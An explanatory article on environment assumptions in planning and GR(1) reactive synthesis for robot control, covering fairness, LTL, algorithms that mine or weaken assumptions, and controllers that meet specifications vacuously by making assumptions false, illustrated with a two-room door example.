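# Explicit environment assumptions in planning and robot control, and detecting when they fail

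## What does it mean to guarantee a plan only under an assumption?

In automated planning and robot control, an environment assumption is a stated condition on how an agent's environment behaves. The agent may be a mobile robot, a program or a circuit, and its environment is everything it doesn't control, such as doors, people, other robots and the values that arrive from its sensors. A guarantee is what the agent will achieve or avoid if the assumptions hold. A planner or synthesis tool uses the assumptions and the guarantee to compute a strategy, a rule that picks the agent's next action based on what has happened so far. Engineers call the strategy a controller once it runs on a machine.

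The tool also produces a proof about a model of the world, usually a finite set of states and the possible steps between them. The proof applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate, so the guarantee is model-relative. The same limit applies to plans whose designers never wrote down an assumption, as actions with more than one possible outcome illustrate.

### Actions with more than one outcome

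When a robot tries to remove block A from a table, it may succeed, or the block may still be on the table. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019) use this example in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* to explain nondeterminism, which means that the agent does not know at planning time which effect an action will have. A nondeterministic planning model therefore lists, for each state s and action a, a set F(a, s) of possible next states. A fixed sequence of actions no longer suffices, because the right next action depends on how the last one turned out. The planner looks for a policy, which in its simplest form is a function from states to actions.

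*Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking* (Cimatti, Pistore, Roveri and Traverso, 2003) sorts plans by how reliably they reach their goal. A weak plan has a chance of success. A strong plan reaches the goal whichever outcomes occur. A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error. It can always still terminate, and if it does, it has reached the goal. "Grip the block, and if it is still on the table, grip again" is strong cyclic but not strong, because the model allows an endless run of failures.

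A strong plan's guarantee depends on the assumption that after action a in state s, the next state will be one of those in F(a, s). Suppose the model contains only "block in the gripper" and "block on the table", and the block falls to the floor. The model has no state for this, so the proof doesn't cover what happens next. Leaving the floor out of F(a, s) assumes that the block never falls there, even if nobody wrote that assumption down.

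The strong cyclic plan needs a further condition, which Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021) state exactly in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (FOND means fully observable and non-deterministic). An infinite run is fair if every state that occurs in it infinitely often is followed infinitely often by each of its possible successors under the policy. A policy is strong cyclic precisely when all its fair runs reach the goal. An infinite run through finitely many states must visit some state infinitely often. If the run is fair, it also visits each successor of that state infinitely often, then each of their successors, and so every state reachable from there. If the goal is one of those states, the run must reach it. Strong plans fit the same scheme if every run counts as fair, which amounts to letting an adversary choose the outcomes.

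Whether fairness is a believable assumption depends on the device. *Generalized Planning with Loops under Strong Fairness Constraints* (De Giacomo, Patrizi and Sardina, 2010) compares two slot machines that have essentially the same description in the planning model. The mechanical one eventually pays out if the gambler keeps playing and has unlimited money. The electronic one may have a bug that makes the gambler lose forever, in which case no plan guarantees a win. A planner that assumes fairness treats the two machines the same way. Fairness may also hold for one effect of an action and fail for another: continued chopping eventually fells a tree, but it does not leave the tree standing infinitely often. Even where fairness holds, it rules out only an endless run of failures and does not limit how many can come before a success.

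Rodriguez and colleagues observe that in strong and strong cyclic planners the fairness assumption is implicit in the model and the solver, so a user cannot freely mix the two kinds of action. Their planner takes fairness conditions as part of the input. In *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis*, D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina (2018) had already characterised fairness as an assumption on the environment and shown that strong cyclic plans are correct for environments that meet it.

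### A language for endless runs

Writing such conditions down takes a language for whole runs, and the usual one is linear temporal logic, or LTL. Its formulas start from propositions, statements like "the door is open" that are true or false at each step. The ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then) combine them, and temporal operators relate one step to others:

- □p ("always p"): p holds now and at every later step.
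- ◇p ("eventually p"): p holds now or at some later step.
- ○p ("next p"): p holds at the following step.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first step. Operators can be nested. For example, □◇p means that at every step of the run, p holds then or at some later step, so p is true infinitely often. ◇□p is stronger because it requires p to hold at every step from some point on.

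Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. If a run violates a safety property, some finite prefix of the run already violates it, whatever happens next. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite prefix, so no finite observation can refute it. For example, □¬p is a safety property because a single step with p violates it, while □◇p is a liveness property because p can still hold infinitely often after a million steps without it.

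Fairness can now become a formula. For every transition in which action a leads from state s to state s′, Aminof and colleagues write

□◇(s ∧ a) → □◇(s ∧ a ∧ ○s′),

which means that if the agent takes a in s infinitely often, the outcome s′ also follows infinitely often. They call this state-action fairness and compare it with stochastic fairness, the assumption that each outcome has some non-zero, perhaps unknown, probability. For goals of the form "reach the target" the two assumptions are interchangeable. For goals about the order of events they are not. One small model of theirs has three positions in a row, l, m and r, and from the middle the single available action leads to either side. The run l, m, r, m, l, m, r, m and so on uses both exits from m infinitely often, so it is state-action fair. Yet it never goes from l to m and straight back to l, something a random walk would do sooner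 or later with probability one. Aminof and colleagues found published planning algorithms whose authors had stated them for state-action fairness although they were correct only for stochastic fairness. "Fairness" had been two assumptions under one name, and only the formulas showed it.

### The GR(1) form and its game

Some tasks have no final state. Patrizi, Lipovetzky and Geffner (2013), in *Fair LTL Synthesis for Non-Deterministic Systems Using Strong Cyclic Planners*, give the example of an agent that monitors a set of rooms and must always return to each of them, which no finite plan can achieve. They also note that their planning method assumes fairness implicitly, while in synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a logical specification, the user typically states that assumption in the input.

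For arbitrary LTL formulas this construction takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, a result that, according to Bloem and colleagues, discouraged many practitioners from trying it on any sizeable system. They work with a fragment called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). A GR(1) specification, in the form that robotics uses, is one large implication:

(θᵉ ∧ □ρᵉ ∧ □◇J₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Jₘ) → (θˢ ∧ □ρˢ ∧ □◇G₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇Gₙ)

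The left side contains the environment assumptions and the right side the guarantees. Each has an initial part θ about the first step, a safety part ρ about every step, and liveness parts (J or G) that must come true again and again. The safety assumption ρᵉ may mention the present values of all variables and the next values of the environment's own variables, but not the agent's next move. The safety guarantee ρˢ may also mention the agent's next move. Solving the problem takes on the order of m·n·N² symbolic steps, where N is the number of states. This is much less computation than full LTL requires, though N can double with each added Boolean variable. The conditional fairness formula above does not fit this fragment, so De Giacomo and colleagues had to translate such conditions into unconditional ones of the form □◇p before they could use a GR(1) method.

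ρᵉ and ρˢ are asymmetric because the algorithm treats the problem as a game between environment and agent. At the start, the environment chooses values for its variables that satisfy θᵉ, and the agent responds with values that satisfy θˢ. In each later round, the environment makes a move that ρᵉ allows, and the agent sees it and responds with a move that ρˢ allows. If play continues forever, the agent wins if all of G₁ to Gₙ are true infinitely often or if some Jᵢ is true only finitely often. The agent also wins if the environment runs out of legal moves. An assumption therefore restricts how the environment may play.

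A specification is realizable if some strategy satisfies it whatever the environment does. If none exists, the environment has a counterstrategy, a way of playing that defeats every strategy of the agent. The environment need not actually be hostile. Treating it as an adversary ensures that the analysis covers every behaviour the assumptions permit, so the controller must be able to handle any behaviour they don't exclude.

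The form is still in use. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, generate GR(1) specifications automatically and have flown a quadcopter under the resulting supervisor. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) keeps the three-part implication and allows it to contain predicates over typed variables, such as real numbers. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) notes that users of the specification language Spectra typically write assumptions and guarantees as separate constraints rather than as a single formula. This makes it easier to find out later which one failed.

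### A class of admissible environments

Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, applied this approach to mobile robots. The user supplies a robot model, a task formula φˢ, and a formula φᵉ that defines a "class of admissible environments". The method divides the floor into convex polygonal cells and assigns each cell a proposition that is true when the robot is inside it. Each yes-or-no sensor reading is also a proposition. Synthesis produces a finite automaton, and each of its moves between cells activates a low-level motion controller that drives the robot into the neighbouring cell from any point in the current one. The guarantee therefore covers the robot's continuous trajectories, provided the environment is admissible.

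In their first example a robot searches for Nemo in four of twelve regions. When it finds him it stays put and turns on its camera, and when he disappears it resumes the search. The assumptions are modest. At the start the robot does not see Nemo, and his sensor reading cannot change while the robot is outside regions 1, 3, 5 and 8:

□((¬r₁ ∧ ¬r₃ ∧ ¬r₅ ∧ ¬r₈) → (○sNemo ↔ sNemo))

There is no substantive liveness assumption, so Nemo may never appear. The designer's assumption is really about the detector. If the detector fires in region 9, the automaton has no transition to take.

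Kress-Gazit and colleagues divide their method's failures into two groups. Some tasks are unrealizable, and the tool reports this before any robot moves. This happened with a robot that herds dogs, cats and mice through 35 regions. The first version of a rule about cats ignored that a dog might appear at the same moment, so it contradicted two other rules and the tool produced no automaton. Other tasks are realizable but fail during execution. This happens only if the environment violates the assumption φᵉ or forces the robot into a move that its model does not contain, for instance when someone picks the robot up and puts it down in a different region.

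The 2009 framework also assumes perfect sensors, which always report the true state of the world. This assumption is stated in the text but appears in neither formula. The controller's correctness depends on it as much as on φᵉ, but no algorithm takes it as input.

### Two rooms and a door

In a constructed example small enough to check by hand, a robot moves between room A, room B and the doorway D that connects them. It must keep visiting both rooms and must never stand in the doorway while the door is closed. It can also lean on a closed door from either room, which keeps the door shut.

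The propositions A, D and B are each true when the robot is in the place with that name, and "lean" is true when the robot leans on the door. The robot controls these four, subject to its rules of motion. The environment controls "open", which is true when the door is open. We assume, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues do, that the robot senses correctly and then acts.

| Part | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
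| Initial assumption | The door starts open | open |
| Safety assumption | The door never closes while the robot is in D | □((D ∧ open) → ○open) |
| Safety assumption | A door the robot leans on stays shut | □(lean → ○¬open) |
| Liveness assumption | The door is open again and again | □◇open |
| Initial guarantee | The robot starts in A, not leaning | A ∧ ¬lean |
| Safety guarantee | The robot is in exactly one place | □((A ∨ D ∨ B) ∧ ¬(A ∧ D) ∧ ¬(A ∧ B) ∧ ¬(D ∧ B)) |
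| Safety guarantee | A room leads only to itself or the doorway | □(A → ○(A ∨ D)) ∧ □(B → ○(B ∨ D)) |
| Safety guarantee | A door that closes on the robot pins it in D | □((D ∧ ○¬open) → ○D) |
| Safety guarantee | The robot leans only on a closed door, from a room | □(lean → (¬open ∧ ¬D)) |
| Safety guarantee | The robot never stands in D with the door closed | □¬(D ∧ ¬open) |
| Liveness guarantee | The robot visits both rooms again and again | □◇A ∧ □◇B |

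Several rows on the guarantee side, such as the one about being pinned, describe the robot's physical limits rather than its duties. They count as guarantees in GR(1) because they restrict which moves the robot may choose.

The winning strategy is to wait in the current room without leaning, enter D as soon as a new reading shows the door open, and move to the other room at the next step. To see that it works, we can start with the robot in A.

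1. While the robot waits, all its safety guarantees hold, since it is not in D. By □◇open, an open reading must come after finitely many steps.
2. When that reading comes, the robot moves into D within the same round. It has sensed before acting, so the door is open in the state it enters.
3. Now D and open are both true, and the assumption that the door never closes on the robot makes the next reading open as well. Nothing pins the robot, and it moves on to B.
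4. In B the door may close at once without harm. The robot waits again, and the same argument takes it back to A.

Every crossing ends after a finite wait and two moves, so the robot visits A and B infinitely often, and the specification is realizable. The proof sets no bound on how long a wait may last.

Removing assumptions one at a time shows which ones the proof depends on. Without □◇open, the environment can close the door at the second step and keep it closed, so the robot never reaches B. If instead the door may close on the robot, the environment can hold it open until the robot steps into D and then shut it, and a robot that stays in A to avoid this never visits B. The proof does not need the assumption that the door starts open, because a robot in A can wait for a closed door to open.

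*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) describes a similar robot, a vacuum cleaner that must visit every room infinitely often provided all doors open infinitely often. An adversarial environment can keep it out of a room by opening the door when the robot is far away and closing it as the robot tries to pass. In the two-room example, the robot prevents the first move by waiting beside the door, and the assumption about the doorway rules out the second.

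The winning strategy does not use leaning, but leaning matters because it lets the robot make □◇open false by its own action. Krishna and colleagues' vacuum cleaner could similarly block a door forever by standing beside it.

### When the assumptions fail

An implication φᵉ → φˢ is true whenever φˢ is true or φᵉ is false. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore state that there is no guarantee about the system's behaviour in an environment that does not satisfy φᵉ. Krishna and colleagues point out that a single broken assumption is enough: if one door in the vacuum cleaner's apartment stays shut for good, the robot satisfies its specification without fulfilling any guarantee, even for rooms it could still reach.

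Which guarantees still hold depends partly on when an assumption fails. The synthesis tool that Conner and colleagues use, slugs, applies what they call strict semantics, which require the agent to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the initial and safety assumptions have held, even if a liveness assumption fails later. The game in the 2009 framework has the same effect because it treats the safety parts as rules of play. On every run that follows the strategy, the safety guarantees therefore hold up to the first breach of an initial or safety assumption, and the liveness guarantees hold if every assumption holds forever.

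Suppose the door jams shut permanently after a year, while the robot is in A. That run violates the liveness assumption, although no one can establish this at any finite time. The robot must still keep out of the doorway, but it no longer has to visit B. It also no longer has to keep visiting A, even though it could do so by staying where it is.

Suppose the door closes while the robot is in D. This violates a safety assumption at a definite step, and the robot has no legal move, because its rules of motion keep it in D, where it must not be. Kress-Gazit and colleagues write that in such cases the automaton will most likely have no valid transition left and execution will halt. Their implementation halts, but the formula does not require it to. Once the door has closed, any behavior satisfies the specification, including shutting down the motors or ramming the door until they burn out.

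## Where do assumptions come from, and when are they too strong?

If a controller's guarantee lapses when an assumption fails, it matters who supplied the assumption and on what grounds. Some assumptions come from a person who knows the domain. Others come from an algorithm that takes an impossible specification and searches for whatever would make it possible. (Robots can also learn assumptions from what they observe while running, usually after an old one has failed.)

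The rule in the Nemo example, that the detector's reading cannot change outside four regions, is of the first kind. It records what the designer believed about a sensor and a building. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, remark that engineers typically add assumptions only as they need them. Even so, people sometimes write assumptions they don't need. The door example assumes that the door starts open, but the proof never uses this. More often, people leave out assumptions they do need. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, attribute this to designers usually having only a rough and incomplete model of the environment. The tool then reports that the specification is unrealizable, and someone has to work out which fact about the world is missing.

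### Turning a counterstrategy into an assumption

A synthesis tool can print a counterstrategy as a graph. For larger systems these graphs are hard to read, so Alur and colleagues let an algorithm analyse them. Their procedure is a loop:

1. Test whether the specification is realizable, and stop if it is.
2. Compute a counterstrategy. Each of its states fixes the values of the environment's variables, and the agent's moves determine which state comes next.
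3. Strip the values from the graph and look for patterns, statements that are true of every path through it. They have the form ◇□ψ, ◇ψ or ◇(ψ₁ ∧ ○ψ₂), where each ψ stands for a set of graph states.
4. Put the values back, but only for variables that the user has picked as likely causes of the trouble.
5. Negate each statement. The results, □◇¬ψ, □¬ψ and □(ψ₁ → ○¬ψ₂), all fit the GR(1) form. Discard any that contradict the assumptions already present, since contradictory assumptions would make every specification trivially realizable.
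6. Add one of the remaining candidates to the assumptions and return to step 1.

Each candidate is false on every path of the counterstrategy, so the environment can no longer use that counterstrategy without breaking an assumption. The environment may still have another winning strategy, so the procedure repeats. The search is breadth-first, to a depth the user sets, and can end without an answer.

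We can run the procedure by hand on the door example. If we delete the liveness assumption □◇open, the environment wins by closing the door at the second step and keeping it closed. This counterstrategy has two states, one with the door open and one with it closed, and the closed state leads back to itself. With "open" as the chosen variable, the procedure generates five candidate assumptions.

| True of every path | Candidate assumption | In words | Result |
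|---|---|---|---|
| ◇□¬open | □◇open | The door is open again and again | Realizable |
| ◇¬open | □open | The door is always open | Realizable |
| ◇(open ∧ ○¬open) | □(open → ○open) | An open door stays open | Realizable |
| ◇(¬open ∧ ○¬open) | □(¬open → ○open) | A closed door opens at the next step | Realizable |
| ◇open | □¬open | The door is never open | Contradicts the initial assumption |

Four of the five assumptions make the specification realizable in a single round. The basic algorithm returns the first one that succeeds, so the order of its queue determines whether the robot relies on the door opening now and then or on it never closing.

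### Weaker and stronger

A formula φ₁ is stronger than φ₂ if φ₁ → φ₂ holds and the two are not equivalent. Every run that satisfies φ₁ then also satisfies φ₂, but some runs satisfy only φ₂. For example, □open is stronger than □(¬open → ○open), which is stronger than □◇open. Because the door starts open here, "an open door stays open" amounts to □open.

Suppose the robot waits in room A for ten steps without leaning, and the door starts open. □open permits only one history of the door, in which it stays open. □(¬open → ○open) permits the 89 histories in which the door is never closed for two steps in a row. □◇open permits all 512 possible histories, because it excludes only infinite runs in which the door eventually shuts for good. If people close the door for an hour every evening, the two stronger assumptions are false and the weakest is true. A controller built from □open may then have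 no transition for a closed door.

An assumption is too strong if a weaker one would also make the specification realizable, because the guarantee then covers fewer environments than it could. The extra strength can still be useful. If we assume that a closed door always opens at the next step, the proof also limits how long the robot waits, and two closed readings in a row refute the assumption. The weaker assumption □◇open, that the door is open infinitely often, doesn't limit the wait, and no finite sequence of readings can refute it.

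The procedure favours weaker assumptions within each form, because it looks for the strongest statements that are true of the counterstrategy and negates them. The negation of a stronger statement is a weaker assumption. But the procedure does not choose between forms, and the user's choice of variables can make the result needlessly strong. In one of Alur and colleagues' examples, the environment controls a request signal and a clear signal. With both signals selected, one pattern yields "clear is never high while request is low", but with only clear selected, it yields the stronger assumption "clear is never high".

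A strong assumption can also be hard to recognise. One solution to the same example consists of □(¬request ∨ ¬clear) and □(request ∨ ¬clear). Each formula alone only restricts when the clear signal can occur, but together they forbid it altogether.

### How well the search works

Alur and colleagues tested their procedure on two specifications. The first describes a lift that serves three floors and may move up only when someone has pressed a button. A designer then requires the lift to visit every floor infinitely often, and the environment wins by never pressing a button. The algorithm produced three candidate assumptions from this counterstrategy. One was inconsistent with the existing assumptions, and each of the other two repaired the specification. The weaker of these two was "someone presses a button again and again", and the stronger was "after any step without a pressed button, someone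 presses one".

The second test used a published specification of AMBA AHB, a protocol for sharing a communication bus between components on a chip. The specification assumes that the signal HREADY, which means that a component has finished processing its data, is high infinitely often. The experimenters deleted this assumption, and the algorithm recovered it from a single counterstrategy of five states. However, they had told the algorithm to build liveness assumptions from HREADY alone, which weakens this evidence. The search also found a repair that implies that one component never requests the bus after the first step. With this repair the proof succeeds, but only for a bus that the component hardly uses.

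Li, Dworkin and Seshia had published a related method in 2011. As Alur and colleagues describe it, the user writes templates, which are formulas with blanks, and the tool fills the blanks with variables or their negations. It keeps a filled-in formula that the counterstrategy satisfies and adds its negation as an assumption. The user controls the form of the assumption but has to guess it in advance, and the number of candidate formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables. In the lift example, a template with three variables gives eight candidates, and the counterstrategy satisfies one of them.

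Both methods depend on the user's idea of what went wrong. *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (Cavezza and Alrajeh, 2016) replaces this with a computation. Its algorithm takes one run of the counterstrategy and an unrealizable core, which is a subset of the guarantees that the environment can defeat. It translates the run and the existing assumptions into a propositional formula P, and the guarantees in the core into a formula Q that contradicts P. It then computes a Craig interpolant, a formula that follows from P, contradicts Q and uses only variables that occur in both. The interpolant isolates the part of the environment's behaviour that defeats the guarantees, and the algorithm negates it to get candidate assumptions.

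In the lift example, the first interpolant covered only the initial step, in which no button is pressed, and its negation contradicted the initial assumption. The algorithm then unrolled the counterstrategy's loop once, treating the first pass as separate steps. The new interpolant led to the same two repairs that Alur and colleagues had found.

Cavezza and Alrajeh compared the two methods on six larger specifications (three versions of the AMBA bus and three robots), allowing up to 24 hours for each. In four of them, more than 15% of the candidates that interpolation generated made the specification realizable. The share for Alur and colleagues' method stayed close to zero, and on two of the specifications it found no solution. On the two smallest robot specifications, interpolation finished in under ten seconds and found two and three solutions, while Alur and colleagues' method ran for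 the full 24 hours and found 873 and 43.

However, the older method was designed to use human judgement, and the experimenters instead gave it five random sets of variables at each step. The comparison therefore shows that interpolation picks variables far better than chance, but not how it compares with an engineer who knows the system. The paper's abstract also claims that its assumptions are weaker than those the baselines produce, but the evaluation counts solutions and targeted cores and doesn't compare how weak the assumptions are.

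Working from a single run can also find assumptions that the pattern search misses. Suppose we delete a different assumption from the door example, that the door never closes while the robot is in D. The environment then wins by closing the door only when the robot is in the doorway. If the robot never leaves A, the door never closes, so "the door closes on the robot" is not true of every path and the pattern search cannot find it. The missing assumption is the negation of that statement. Interpolation can find this assumption because its candidates may mention the robot's current position, but only if the algorithm, which picks a run at random, picks one in which the robot enters D.

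### The smallest sufficient assumption

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, had earlier tried to compute assumptions that are as weak as possible. An assumption must be sufficient, meaning that it makes the specification realizable, and some environment must be able to satisfy it whatever the system does. The second condition rules out assumptions that no environment can guarantee, such as "false".

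There is often no weakest sufficient assumption. In one example, a system must either keep its output high until a first input arrives or keep it low until a second input arrives. "The first input eventually arrives" is sufficient, because the system can hold its output high and wait. "The second input eventually arrives" is sufficient for the same reason, with the output held low. But "one of them eventually arrives" is not sufficient, because the system must set its output before either input arrives, and the input it waits for may never come. A weakest assumption would have to permit everything that either of the first two permits, so it would be no stronger than this third one and would also be insufficient.

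Comparing assumptions by the runs they permit can also mislead. Suppose a system must produce an output one step after every input and must never produce outputs at two steps in a row. The natural assumption is that inputs never arrive twice in a row. Chatterjee and colleagues construct a weaker sufficient assumption that also permits any run in which the system at some point produces an output without an input. The environment can then send inputs freely in exactly those runs, so the weaker assumption adds a restriction on the system, which can succeed only by never producing such an output.

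They therefore measure size on the graph of the game between system and environment. Their algorithm has two steps. To follow them on the door example, we start from the robot's guarantees and keep only the rule that a door stays shut while the robot leans on it.

The first step finds all positions from which the two players could still satisfy the specification if they cooperated, and forbids every environment move that leaves this set. In the example, the only such move shuts the door on a robot in D, so this step produces the doorway assumption that the pattern search could not find. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the set of forbidden moves is the unique smallest among those that do not restrict the system, and that an algorithm can compute it in polynomial time.

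The second step adds fairness. It marks some environment moves and assumes that if the play reaches the start of a marked move infinitely often, the environment makes that move infinitely often. Finding the smallest sufficient set of marks is NP-hard, so no one knows an efficient method for it. The algorithm starts with every environment move marked and removes marks one at a time as long as the assumption remains sufficient. No mark can be removed from the final set, though a smaller sufficient set may exist. For the door, two marked moves remain: a closed door opening while the robot waits in A without leaning, and the same move in B.

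This result is weaker than the □◇open that a person would write, because it requires nothing of the door while the robot leans on it. It is also harder to use, because each mark is a conditional fairness formula, which does not fit GR(1). For a specification from hardware design, Chatterjee and colleagues obtained an assumption that they could not write as an LTL formula, so they printed it as an automaton. Alur and colleagues object that users may find such an automaton difficult to understand, and they accept stronger assumptions to keep the formulas short.

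For systems with several controllers, researchers now look for permissive assumptions, which allow every cooperative behaviour of the other components under which a controller can still meet its specification. An algorithm computes an assumption for each component, then revises them in rounds until each assumption matches what the other components can guarantee.

### What the proof needs and what the world does

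All these methods are limited by their input, the specification, which doesn't describe how the actual door behaves. Chatterjee and colleagues describe their approach as deriving assumptions "from the specification alone". Any of the four successful candidates in the table would complete the proof, but in most buildings at least three of them are false. If a tool adds a mined assumption automatically and reports that the specification is now realizable, the designer has a correct proof about an environment that may not exist. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues advise being especially sceptical of assumptions on components that interact physically with the environment, as most of a robot's components do.

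Defenders of mining can reply that a person is supposed to check the result. A designer learns very little from "unrealizable", but someone who knows the building can accept or reject the claim that "this works if the door is open again and again". Alur and colleagues made such a judgement when they called the weaker of their two lift assumptions more reasonable. Nothing in the specification favours it, but they know how people use lifts. *Mining Missing Assumptions from Counter-Examples* describes a similar practice in hardware verification, where a method extracts assumptions from several failed checks of the same property, filters them and returns a few to the user for review.

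Algorithms can also weaken assumptions that a person has already written. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues describe a method by Topcu and others that starts from a realizable GR(1) specification and weakens its safety assumptions as far as possible, in much finer steps than a human would take. The guarantee then depends on less of what the designer believes about the world.

The reply holds only if someone can carry out the review. An engineer can judge two sentences about lift buttons, but no one will read 873 alternative repairs for a self-balancing robot. A designer who finds every candidate assumption implausible has reason to doubt that the robot can be guaranteed to complete the task in that building. This is not proof, because the search covers only assumptions with certain forms and variables and may have missed one that is both sufficient and true.

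## Can a controller meet its specification by breaking the assumption?

A controller can satisfy "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold" either by achieving the guarantees or by making an assumption false, which satisfies the implication vacuously. In the vacuous case, the controller itself causes the failure, whereas in the failures described so far, the world did not behave as a designer or an algorithm had supposed. The synthesis tool still counts the result as a success.

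The robot in the door example can do this by leaning. Take a strategy that crosses between the rooms while the door is open and, at the first closed reading, leans on the door and never stops:

1. The door cannot close while the robot is in D, so at the first closed reading the robot is in a room, where its rules permit leaning.
2. A door the robot leans on stays shut, so the next reading is closed as well, and the robot leans again.
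3. The door never opens after that, so □◇open is false and the whole implication is true.

If the door never closes, the robot never leans, and it visits both rooms forever. The leaning strategy therefore wins the GR(1) game whether or not the door ever closes, as does waiting beside the door. The strict semantics of slugs do not exclude the leaning strategy, because leaning violates no safety guarantee. The tool cannot determine from the specification which of the two winning strategies the designer wanted.

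### Assumptions that the environment can fulfil

One response is to restrict what counts as an assumption. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) accepts an LTL formula ω as an environment assumption only if it is environment-realizable, which means that the environment has a strategy that makes ω true whatever the agent does. This excludes a formula that says the agent will eventually perform a certain action, because the agent may decide never to perform it. Rules about physical space usually qualify, for instance "if the robot is in room 1 and moves, it is in room 1 or room 4 at the next step". Testing whether an arbitrary LTL formula is environment-realizable is as hard as LTL synthesis itself.

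Their definition of success also differs from the implication. An agent strategy achieves a goal γ under ω if it achieves γ against every environment strategy that realizes ω. If no environment strategy realized ω, every agent strategy would vacuously achieve every goal under ω.

A small example shows how requiring the goal only against environments that guarantee the assumption differs from requiring the implication. The environment first sets y, and the agent then sets x. The assumption is y → x and the goal is y → ¬x. An environment that sets y to true cannot guarantee the assumption, since the agent may set x to false. Every environment that guarantees the assumption therefore sets y to false, and the goal holds whatever the agent does. But an agent that always sets x to true violates the implication when y is true, because the assumption holds and the goal does not.

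The two problems nevertheless have solutions in exactly the same cases. If no agent strategy satisfies ω → γ, then by a general theorem about such games, the environment has a strategy that makes ω true and γ false whatever the agent does. Because this strategy guarantees ω, it is one of the environments against which the agent has to succeed, and no agent strategy succeeds against it. A planner can therefore solve the problem by running an ordinary synthesis tool on ω → γ.

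The door assumptions pass the test once one of them is reworded. The test covers whatever the agent does, including leaning on an open door, which the specification forbids only in its guarantees. That rule describes a physical limit, so we can move it into the assumption, which becomes □((lean ∧ ¬open ∧ ¬D) → ○¬open). The environment can then fulfil every assumption by never closing the door.

Never closing the door is the only environment strategy that fulfils the assumptions whatever the robot does. If the environment ever closes the door, the robot may lean on it from then on, and □◇open fails. The definition therefore admits only the environment in which the door never closes, and the leaning strategy succeeds there because the robot never has a closed door to lean on. Aminof and colleagues argue that their notion of assumption prevents the agent from winning by making the assumption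 false. In the door example, it does so only by excluding every building in which someone closes the door.

### Well-separated assumptions

Klein and Pnueli introduced a stronger condition, well-separation, in 2010, and Maoz and Ringert later gave an algorithm that tests for it. Assumptions are well-separated if the agent cannot force the environment to violate them from any state that the environment can reach while respecting its initial and safety assumptions. Realizability by the environment requires only that it have at least one safe way to play, whereas well-separation requires every legal way to be safe. The environment may legally close the door while the robot stands in A, but the robot can then hold the door shut, so the door assumptions are not well-separated.

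The test that Conner and colleagues describe reuses the ordinary GR(1) algorithm. It drops the agent's initial and safety guarantees and replaces its liveness guarantee with "false", which no run can satisfy, so the agent can win only if the environment breaks an assumption. If the algorithm finds a winning state that the environment can reach, the assumptions are not well-separated. The test also shows whether the agent can force the violation from every legal start or only from some later state, and whether an initial, safety or liveness assumption fails. In the door example, the robot can force a liveness violation, but only after the door has closed.

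The test drops the agent's guarantees, so its result depends on whether the designer wrote a rule as an assumption or as a guarantee. With the original assumption □(lean → ○¬open), the robot in the test may lean on an open door, and the test would show that the robot can force a violation from the start.

A designer can repair the example by replacing □◇open with □◇(open ∨ lean), which does not require the door to open while the robot leans on it. A robot that leans forever now satisfies the assumption, so it fails the specification because it must still visit the other room and cannot reach it. The waiting strategy still meets the specification because it never leans, which makes the old and new assumptions equivalent for it.

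### Controllers that leave the environment a way to comply

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck report in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) that tools such as slugs regularly produce controllers that violate assumptions, so they change the algorithm that picks the strategy instead of repairing the assumptions.

Their example is a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the only way to change rows is through the middle column. A robot starts in the lower right cell and must keep visiting the upper left and lower right cells. A moving obstacle starts in the lower left cell, and the assumption is that it keeps visiting the lower left and upper right cells. Each moves at most one cell at a time, only into a free cell, and the obstacle moves first.

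The designer wants the robot and the obstacle to take turns. The robot would wait until the obstacle has gone up, enter the middle of the lower row, wait again until the obstacle reaches its corner, and then go up to its own corner. The controller from slugs also lets the obstacle go up first. Then it drives the robot into the lower left cell, one of the two cells the obstacle must keep visiting, and leaves it there. If the obstacle waits at the start, the robot parks in the middle passage instead. In both cases the obstacle can no longer satisfy the liveness assumption, so the robot no longer has to visit anything.

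Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement called non-conflictingness. After any finite stretch of play that follows the robot's strategy, the environment must still have some way to continue that fulfils all its liveness assumptions. Whether a strategy meets this requirement depends on all the runs it permits. If the obstacle never reaches its corner in one run, it may never have tried, or the robot may have blocked it, and telling which requires looking at the other runs the strategy permits. A GR(1) formula is evaluated on each run separately, so no rewriting of it can express the requirement.

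The standard algorithm builds up the set of winning states in three nested loops. It adds states from which the robot can force progress towards its current goal, and states from which the robot can keep some assumption from coming true. In one worked example, both kinds of state receive the same rank, so a strategy that follows the ranks does not distinguish between approaching the goal and blocking the environment.

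The new algorithm has a fourth loop and a stricter rule. When the robot cannot force progress, a state enters the set only if two conditions hold:

- At least one possible next state is already known to have a path to the goal.
- The robot can force the next state to be either one of those or another candidate state in which the assumption is still unfulfilled.

The environment may delay the robot in such states. But if it keeps fulfilling its assumptions, the robot gets through.

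The method requires every run that fulfils the guarantees to fulfil the assumptions too, because a path to the robot's goal may not let the environment meet its assumptions. The door example has this property, since the robot cannot keep visiting both rooms unless the door is open again and again. If a specification lacks this property, Majumdar and colleagues add the missing assumptions to the robot's goals. This does not change the implication, because A → G is equivalent to A → (G ∧ A).

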